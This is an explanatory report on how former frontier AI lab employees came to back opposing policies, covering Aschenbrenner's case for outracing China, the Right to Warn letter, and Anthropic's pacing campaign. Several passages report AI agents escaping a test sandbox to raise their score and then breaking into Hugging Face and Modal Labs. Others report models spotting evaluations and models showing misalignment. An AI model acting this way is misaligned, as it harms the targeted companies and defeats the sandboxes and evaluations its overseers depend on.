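# How former employees of frontier AI labs came to advocate opposed policies

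## Who the former insiders are and what they know

Since 2024, some former employees of the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence have campaigned publicly over how governments should handle it. Their disagreements with one another became public in the first week of June 2024. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without punishment. One of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, went further and told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build human-level AI. OODA Loop carried the newspaper's report in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*.

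That same week Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He also thought the technology could go catastrophically wrong, but he concluded that the United States and its allies had to develop it before China did. He and Kokotajlo had both left OpenAI in April 2024.

### The terms of the argument

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *former insider* is a person who has left a frontier lab and now speaks publicly on AI policy. This includes people who now run another lab, such as Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and runs Anthropic.

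These people mostly argue about AI systems more capable than today's. OpenAI uses the term *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, for autonomous systems that can do the most economically valuable work people now do (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). *Superintelligence* means AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many former insiders expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. In 2024, Aschenbrenner roughly estimated that hundreds of millions of AGIs working on AI research could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He took a decade's progress to be equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in computing power.

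On 4 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic warned that AI might be nearing the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Such warnings reflect a fear of *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. The 2024 letter said that loss of control could end in human extinction.

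The *race premise* is the claim that if one developer or country slows down, a more dangerous rival will take the lead. Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two labs may both prefer slowing down together to racing, but if only one slows, it loses the market to the other. Each lab therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does, and both end up with the result they liked less. An agreement that each side could enforce on the other would change this calculation, so people who accept the premise can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Aschenbrenner concluded that America should speed up. "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, conceded that "intense competitive pressure" stops any lab from slowing down alone, and asked Washington to back an international framework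 that could slow everyone.

*Pacing*, in that sense, is deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. A *pause* halts the training or deployment of more capable AI for a set time or until conditions are met. *Export controls* are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, in this debate mainly to China. In a *third-party audit*, outsiders with access to non-public information check a lab's safety and security claims.

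### The people

"Former insider" covers people with very different careers. Miles Brundage spent six years at OpenAI, while Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. The last column lists posts as of early December 2026 unless the entry gives another date.

| Person | Lab and role | Time there | Manner of exit | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, vice president of research | 2016–2020 | Resigned; founded Anthropic with colleagues in 2021 | Chief executive of Anthropic |
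| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, researcher on controlling AI smarter than people | 2023–April 2024 | OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak; he disputes the allegation | Runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness LP |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | 2022–April 2024 | Resigned and refused to sign the exit agreement | Leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, policy researcher | 2018–October 2024 | Resigned | Founder of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI labs |
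| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, safety researcher | By March 2024–2026 | Resigned over a Pentagon contract | Unemployed when he published his reasons in July 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, then Anthropic, researcher | About three years in all, to September 2026 | Resigned in a public post | Had named no new employer when he resigned |

Turner left after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Coxon's resignation drew by far the largest audience. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. He spent only four months at Anthropic, so most of his first-hand knowledge of frontier labs comes from OpenAI.

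The signatories of the 2024 letter belong in the same group. Besides Kokotajlo, they included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February.

### What lab work shows

The letter's signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how well protective measures work, and how likely various harms are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share any of this information with governments, and none to share it with the public.

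In 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of risk in the company's own safety framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also said unreleased OpenAI models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes act against the goals their makers intended. The people who ran the tests had those results before anyone outside could ask about them. They also see everyday model behaviour that is never announced. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models recognising when someone is testing them is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model can recognise a test, its good conduct there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

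Staff can also see problems developing. The best-documented example is the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. It ran the test in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a higher score on the test.

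AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July. Fortune (2026), citing the company's analysis, reported that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but that together the attempts gave them access. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and that they had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger system that OpenAI had not yet released, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

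Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic made a similar one about its own models. Axios noted that Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake and had not escaped.

OpenAI also disclosed two earlier incidents. In May, its agents had used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. An employee close to those systems could have been worried roughly two months before the public knew of any reason for concern.

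Researchers see less of how management makes decisions. Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI, some 16 remained by August 2024. He also described the communications and lobbying staff's growing influence over what researchers could publish. But he said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes when the board fired Altman in November 2023 and then took him back. Turner spent months lobbying executives against the Pentagon contract, and learned from a group chat that Google had signed it.

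### What it does not show

Working at a frontier lab doesn't teach researchers whether China's government would keep racing during an American slowdown or honor a treaty it had signed. People with intelligence sources or long experience of Chinese politics are better placed to judge that. Lab engineers can help a little with verification, because they know how much computing power a large training run needs and so what an inspector would have to look for, but they don't know whether a state could hide the data center. Like everyone else, former insiders can only guess what Congress will do.

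Aschenbrenner wrote in a note at the front of his essay that all of it was based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". He had good reason to write that, since OpenAI had just fired him over an alleged leak. But if the note is accurate, his case for outracing China does not depend on confidential knowledge, and readers can judge it as they would any other essay on foreign policy.

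Former insiders also cannot see the future, even if they have watched the newest models at work. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expects that it will, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His account of the present deserves the weight of testimony, while his prediction is an argument about incentives that an outside economist could also make. People with inside experience also interpret the same progress differently. In August 2024 Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the researchers who thought it was decades away. Progress since then has favoured the shorter estimate, but the two men's access to frontier research could not have settled the question at the time.

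### What they are free to tell

Former employees do not always tell what they know, and money is one reason. Start-up staff commonly accept lower salaries in return for equity, a share in the company that may later be worth millions. Equity *vests* when the employee has worked there long enough to own it. Until May 2024, OpenAI tied departing employees' vested equity to a *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract in which they promised not to criticise the company.

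On 17 May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Secrecy clauses are routine in the technology industry, but IT Brew (2024) noted that threatening equity already earned was unusual. It was also unclear how far a court would enforce such an agreement. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that polices employers' treatment of workers, had restricted these clauses in severance agreements, though its decision did not cover supervisors.

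Altman apologised the next day. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Four days later Vox published leaked company papers that made his claim not to have known harder to accept. According to Business Insider's summary, they showed that in April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Piper found passages in those documents that gave the company sweeping powers.

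On 23 May OpenAI gave way and told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and it dropped the wording from its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign when he left, when refusal looked likely to cost him about $2 million, kept his equity.

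The retreat let people criticise OpenAI but not disclose what they had learned there, because their confidentiality agreements were separate contracts that stayed in force. Twelve days later the open letter's signatories complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. These limits also hurt their credibility. Platformer observed in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the Times report contained only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The agreements may explain why the charges had so little detail, or there may have been little more to disclose, and an outside reader cannot easily tell which.

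Equity still matters, now that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public. A former employee who holds stock loses money if people believe their warning, which makes the warning more credible and the silence of others harder to interpret. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios he had nothing left to gain from its valuation. But he still owns equity in OpenAI.

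## Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for outracing China

Aschenbrenner's argument for speed has four steps. AI will soon be able to do the work of AI researchers. Once it can, it will improve so quickly that superintelligence follows within about a year. The first country to get superintelligence will be able to defeat any other. America therefore has to be first, and by a wide enough margin that it can slow down without losing its lead when the technology looks dangerous. He wanted the lead partly for the sake of safety, which a reader can easily miss because so much of the essay is about war.

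### Counting orders of magnitude

The first step rests on a forecasting method Aschenbrenner calls "counting the OOMs". An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a tenfold increase. He counts the growth of *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in how efficiently the training methods use it. If a lab trains its next model with ten times the computing power, and better algorithms get ten times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows 100-fold, or two OOMs.

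Aschenbrenner used public estimates that computing power was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2-fold, and that algorithms were improving at the same rate. Over four years, each trend adds two orders of magnitude, for a combined 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. His best guess for the four years to the end of 2027 was higher, about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, because he thought somebody might well build a training cluster costing more than $100 billion. If GPT-4 took three months to train, or about 130,000 minutes, a lab with 100,000 times the effective compute could train it in a little over a minute.

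The four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had brought a gain of similar size, 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. In 2019 GPT-2 could barely count to five, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students on tests such as the SAT and advanced-placement exams. He reasoned that another such jump could produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his term for letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or more time to reason. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that such changes raised GPT-4's score on a set of agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40% with the same base model.

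The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that more effective compute will keep producing more ability, and Aschenbrenner admitted that progress could stall if labs ran out of text to train on. Progress didn't stall, and by June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, but his 2027 date looks much less far-fetched now than when he published it.

### From automated research to military dominance

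In the essay's second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He expected this to speed up research only tenfold, producing a decade of progress in a year, because testing an idea in machine learning takes chips as well as thought, and the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers do.

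Colleagues at AI labs had told Aschenbrenner that a team could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten if it avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. The counterargument he found most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury, who noted that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier labs. If that is because they lack chips, adding millions of artificial researchers might help much less than Aschenbrenner supposed. His tenfold figure is a judgment about how far ingenuity can substitute for hardware.

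Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 as his example of a decisive military lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because the leading country could get through decades of weapons research in that time. He thought it might even allow that country to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, using better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage launchers.

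This is the most speculative part of the essay. The Gulf War coalition in 1991 had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a lab with a highly capable model still has to turn designs into factories and equipment. Aschenbrenner conceded that unknown "frictions" could slow this down. He answered that superhuman hacking alone might disable an enemy's forces, in which case a lead of months could be decisive.

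He also had to explain why the race would be close, since Chinese models in 2024 were at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. He thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make chips good enough for AI, though Huawei's cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He called how many China could produce a critical open question. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States had. If American labs could keep their better algorithms secret, the advantage might equal that of a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger.

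Aschenbrenner did not think a treaty would solve the problem. Cold War arms agreements left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. With superintelligence, he argued, a country that secretly broke an agreement could win outright within months. He therefore wanted America to gain a clear lead before negotiating. China would then know it could not win, and Washington could offer non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for common safety rules. Kokotajlo, who led work on the "AI 2027" scenario, expects a similarly fast transition but wants the agreement first.

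### What he wanted Washington to do

Aschenbrenner put security first. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he wanted to protect both a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished system, and *algorithmic secrets*, the methods for building the next one. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model. He considered the secrets more urgent, because labs were already developing the key ideas and an employee could pass many of them on in a conversation.

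Labs should at once adopt the standards of a secretive trading firm, he wrote, and then move with government help to something much stricter:

- data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, including those that run models as well as those that train them
- security clearances and constant monitoring for researchers, who would work in rooms built for handling classified material
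- approval from more than one person before anyone can run code
- regular attempts by the National Security Agency, or a similar body, to break in

No lab would adopt these security measures on its own, because its competitors would benefit if the measures slowed it by 10%. But the country as a whole would do better with research at 90% of full speed and its secrets intact than at full speed with China copying everything.

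He wanted the largest clusters built in the United States or close democratic allies. He warned against building them in the Middle East, where a government might seize a data center or let someone steal the model weights. The biggest cluster he foresaw would cost a trillion dollars and need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of American electricity generation. He proposed powering it with natural gas from roughly 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year. The power plants would cost about another $100 billion. He also wanted exemptions from environmental review and easier permits for transmission lines. The location of chip factories worried him less. He compared having them abroad to relying on foreign uranium, and having the data centers abroad to storing nuclear bombs there. He still praised the export controls already in force.

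His argument leads to "The Project", his name for an American government effort to build superintelligence. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that it would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. It might be a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government rather than a nationalisation, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge into it (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund it, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials.

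Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, though he clearly also thought it was the best of several bad options. He described himself as a believer in the private sector who had changed his mind about AGI after joining a lab. He concluded that start-ups could not protect such a technology from spies and that their chief executives should not command it. He wrote that OpenAI's governance had "collapsed" the first time anyone tested it, apparently referring to the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

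Aschenbrenner proposed two groups of countries. Japan, South Korea, Britain and the other NATO allies would help build superintelligence, under an agreement like the secret one Churchill and Roosevelt made in Quebec in 1943 to pool their work on the atomic bomb. A wider group, including countries that are not democracies, would share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects to build it and accepted limits on dangerous uses. This offer follows the bargain behind the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

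Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a lead of about two years. He argued that neither side would dare to stop if the lead were only two months, but that a two-year lead would let America delay by six months in the middle of the transition, or use much of its computing power to make the systems controllable.

### The dismissal

Aschenbrenner had also quarrelled with OpenAI about security. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety research document, which the company considered a leak of sensitive information.

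Aschenbrenner gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a fuller account of his firing in June 2024. He said he had written a memo in 2023 that called OpenAI's defences against foreign theft badly inadequate. By his account, he sent it to members of the board after a serious security incident some weeks later, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. In July 2024, OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

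If Aschenbrenner did write the memo in 2023, he was worried about espionage well before he had any grievance over being fired. He is still a party to the dispute, and much of what he wrote about lax security at the labs comes from talk at San Francisco parties and stories from friends. His best evidence was a scale of security levels that Google DeepMind had published. Level 4 on that scale might give a lab some chance against the most capable states, and DeepMind put itself at level 0.

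### The programme in late 2026

The energy build-out he wanted has come closer to happening than some of his other proposals. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reported that AI was driving proposals for enormous gas-fired power projects, though Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor said it was "nearly impossible" to tell which ones had a real chance. The Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* put the American build-out of natural gas for AI at twice China's. That comparison is skewed in America's favor because gas provides only a small share of Chinese electricity.

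The US has loosened the export controls Aschenbrenner admired. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

How much that matters depends on how many good chips China can make itself. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips and thought China might outbuild America, but he left open how many chips it could produce. If Chinese factories fall short, new power stations alone will not let China catch up, and imported H200s will become more valuable to it.

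If China's largest cluster had a tenth of the computing power of America's, the gap would be one order of magnitude. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, China would need two years to close it if America stood still. That matches the lead he asked for, but the calculation doesn't include theft. He estimated that stolen algorithms could be worth as much to China as a cluster ten times larger, which would close the gap immediately.

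The Project does not exist. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI in November 2024, five months after the essay appeared. Yet *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) described AI development as mainly private, with little oversight. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research but does not bring the frontier labs under government command. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not merged, and two of them are preparing to go public, which is hardly a move towards a government-run merger. Aschenbrenner's window for The Project runs to 2028, so his forecast could still come true.

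Lab security has probably improved since 2024, but not to the standard Aschenbrenner set. In 2025 Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major labs assume China has probably already got in and could take whatever it wanted. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise said AI companies were far from able to withstand a determined state. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. No spies were involved, but Aschenbrenner had also called security the first line of defence against AI systems that nobody can control, and had wanted labs to test the most dangerous ones on isolated machines.

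### The case against him

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses him of helping to start the race he claims only to describe. It argues that if officials come to see AI as a contest for national survival, they will turn to secrecy and military force, and China will respond in kind. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to deal with the great threats of the 20th century because they treated them as matters of national security rather than as dangers to humanity as a whole.

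Aschenbrenner answers that the race does not depend on him, because both governments will notice once AI can transform an army. He said he did not know what China's leaders intended, but thought it reckless to assume they would hold back. He seems right that governments will notice, since Washington had restricted chip exports to China in 2022, well before his essay. But rhetoric can affect how hard each side races, and Beijing can read in his plan that America intends to gain the power to disarm it.

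In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI could backfire. They proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead (Fortune, 2025). A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a two-year lead is much less useful if the rival does so. Aschenbrenner also recognized this danger, writing that both sides would be strongly tempted to disable each other's data centers and that America would have to defend its own against outright attack.

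Aschenbrenner himself argued that if China can steal what American labs discover, American speed helps China as well, which weakens the case for racing without his security programme. But that programme might slow research more than he suggested. He used a 10% slowdown as an illustration, whereas *Implications of the AI security gap* warned that protection against states would slow research "a lot". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) added that Chinese components run through the data-center supply chain and could carry hidden means of spying or sabotage, while Taiwan manufactures and packages most AI chips. Replacing those suppliers would take years. A country might therefore lose much of its lead by securing its labs properly, though without that security it might never have had a lead.

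Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, overlapping with Aschenbrenner. He left in November 2024 and announced his departure on X the following January, calling the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no lab knew how to make such systems reliably pursue human goals, and that the faster the labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find out in time. He also argued that even if one lab wanted to be careful, its competitors could cut corners to catch up, which pushed all of them to hurry. He wanted the labs to be candid about the safety regulation needed to stop this.

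Adler and Aschenbrenner agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and he wrote that failure could be catastrophic and that no lab had shown much willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But he was optimistic that researchers could extend existing methods, which he thought would probably work for systems somewhat smarter than people, and that those systems could help with the next generation. He had no solution for the vastly smarter systems that would come later, and proposed only to gain more time to find one.

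They disagree about whether anyone would use that time. Aschenbrenner relied on The Project to make that decision, because a merged lab would have no domestic rival and could pause while China was still behind. In late 2026 the labs have not merged, so if Anthropic slows down, OpenAI can pass it regardless of what China does. A two-year national lead therefore does not let any one company pause for two years without being overtaken. This makes Adler's objection stronger against the race as it exists than against the one Aschenbrenner proposed. Even Amodei, who also wants to keep democracies ahead of China, now argues for a slower pace.

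### The fund

After OpenAI, Aschenbrenner started an investment firm rather than going into government or research. The firm, Situational Awareness, is named after his essay and built on its forecasts. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reviewed the essay that June and already described him as the firm's founder. In the essay, he predicted that Nvidia would take in more than $200 billion in 2025, well above what he said Wall Street analysts expected, and wrote that investors had still not fully priced in the AI boom.

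For two years the bet paid off. Son (2026) reported for CNBC, in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, that the fund had gained more than 1,000% by June 2026 and held $45 billion in assets at its peak in early July. It had reportedly borrowed up to four times its own money to buy shares, so a fall in semiconductor stocks became a crisis. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, attributed the crisis partly to the fund's bets against software companies such as Adobe, whose shares rose. Lenders demanded more cash. By 30 July the fund had sold all its leveraged stock positions at a discount to Citadel, a rival firm, and was left with around $10 billion. It had also been offering investors a stake it held in Anthropic.

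The fund survived and returned to the market a week later with a $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reported that the fund then built another substantial portfolio of AI shares and options before prices fell again in October. By November, Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch that would include trading with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

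The crash is weak evidence about whether superintelligence is coming, since a heavily indebted investor can be right about a technology and still go broke in a bad month. The fund matters more as a conflict of interest. Aschenbrenner urged the government to clear the way for chips, data centers and power plants, and then invested in companies that supply them. He stood to make money if people believed him, whereas Coxon gave up shares to speak.

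Aschenbrenner is not known to have withdrawn or revised the essay's policy proposals. He wrote it in June 2024, before OpenAI or Anthropic had disclosed that its models were breaking into other companies' systems.

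## Why Anthropic's founders left to compete and now ask for a slower pace

Dario Amodei left OpenAI more than three years before Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo. He concluded that people who feared what AI might do should build it themselves, more carefully than anyone else. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, he founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. Since June 2026 the company has also been asking governments to help slow the industry down.

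### The founding argument

At OpenAI, Amodei led the project that produced GPT-3. The Decoder reported that he said he left because he no longer trusted the leadership's sincerity, not because of a technical disagreement. OpenAI's top leaders made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he asked "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision". His sister Daniela, who runs Anthropic with him, told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something".

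Anthropic's founders left to pursue a theory about how to make AI safer. Its starting point, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), was that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and that the founders were not confident it would go well. Dubach divides the rest of the theory into two claims. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reach the frontier, so it is better for them to be there. The second is that, once there, they can make rivals compete on safety.

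In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this second idea the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes a safety technique or adopts a careful practice, and other labs copy it because they want the same staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

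The argument depends heavily on the premise that other labs would race to build powerful AI anyway. If they would build it just as fast without Anthropic, the company adds little danger by joining them. If Anthropic's presence makes them hurry, it has to improve their safety enough to make up for the lost time. Amodei concedes the difficulty. His strategy works best for the company in the lead, but a leading company speeds up the whole field.

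Anthropic may once have meant to avoid this by staying slightly behind. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses its leaders of letting early investors and staff believe that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, such as Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Amodei was admitting that his company struggled to reconcile its founding mission with commercial pressure.

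### The petition

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' petition, followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The petition asked only that Washington back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that nobody can yet do so across the whole industry. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought many people had signed because they could do so without believing it was time to slow down.

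It had 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison wrote about it. The signatories were overwhelmingly current staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. It sorts them by current employer, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz quoted a count that nearly 10% of Anthropic's workforce had signed, compared with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September.

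Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, so signing it took much less courage than signing the 2024 letter. The petition is good evidence that employees inside the labs commonly worry about the pace of AI, but it shows less about what they would say against their employers' wishes.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, called the wording soft-pedalled. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed similarly about whether a bridge was safe, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if their joint statement opened with the prospect of better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the text understated the danger but thought this was necessary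 to get so many senior people to sign.

### What Amodei means by pacing

On 12 September Amodei went further than the petition and called for slower progress now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he defined pacing as ensuring that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they do. Labs would keep training models, and progress would "still seem fast".

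Two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

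Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he now believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

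He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
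3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman replied the same day, agreeing and saying that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. This counts in favour of the Race to the Top, since a rival quickly promised to match a demanding commitment. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But President Trump said pacing would give China an advantage, called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026).

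The White House has since moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. He writes in the second essay that the White House recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence, and has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Why he will not stop alone

Anthropic argues that pausing by itself would achieve little. In a passage that Downes (2026) quoted in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider public deliberation that is missing. This argument extends the race premise to American rivals.

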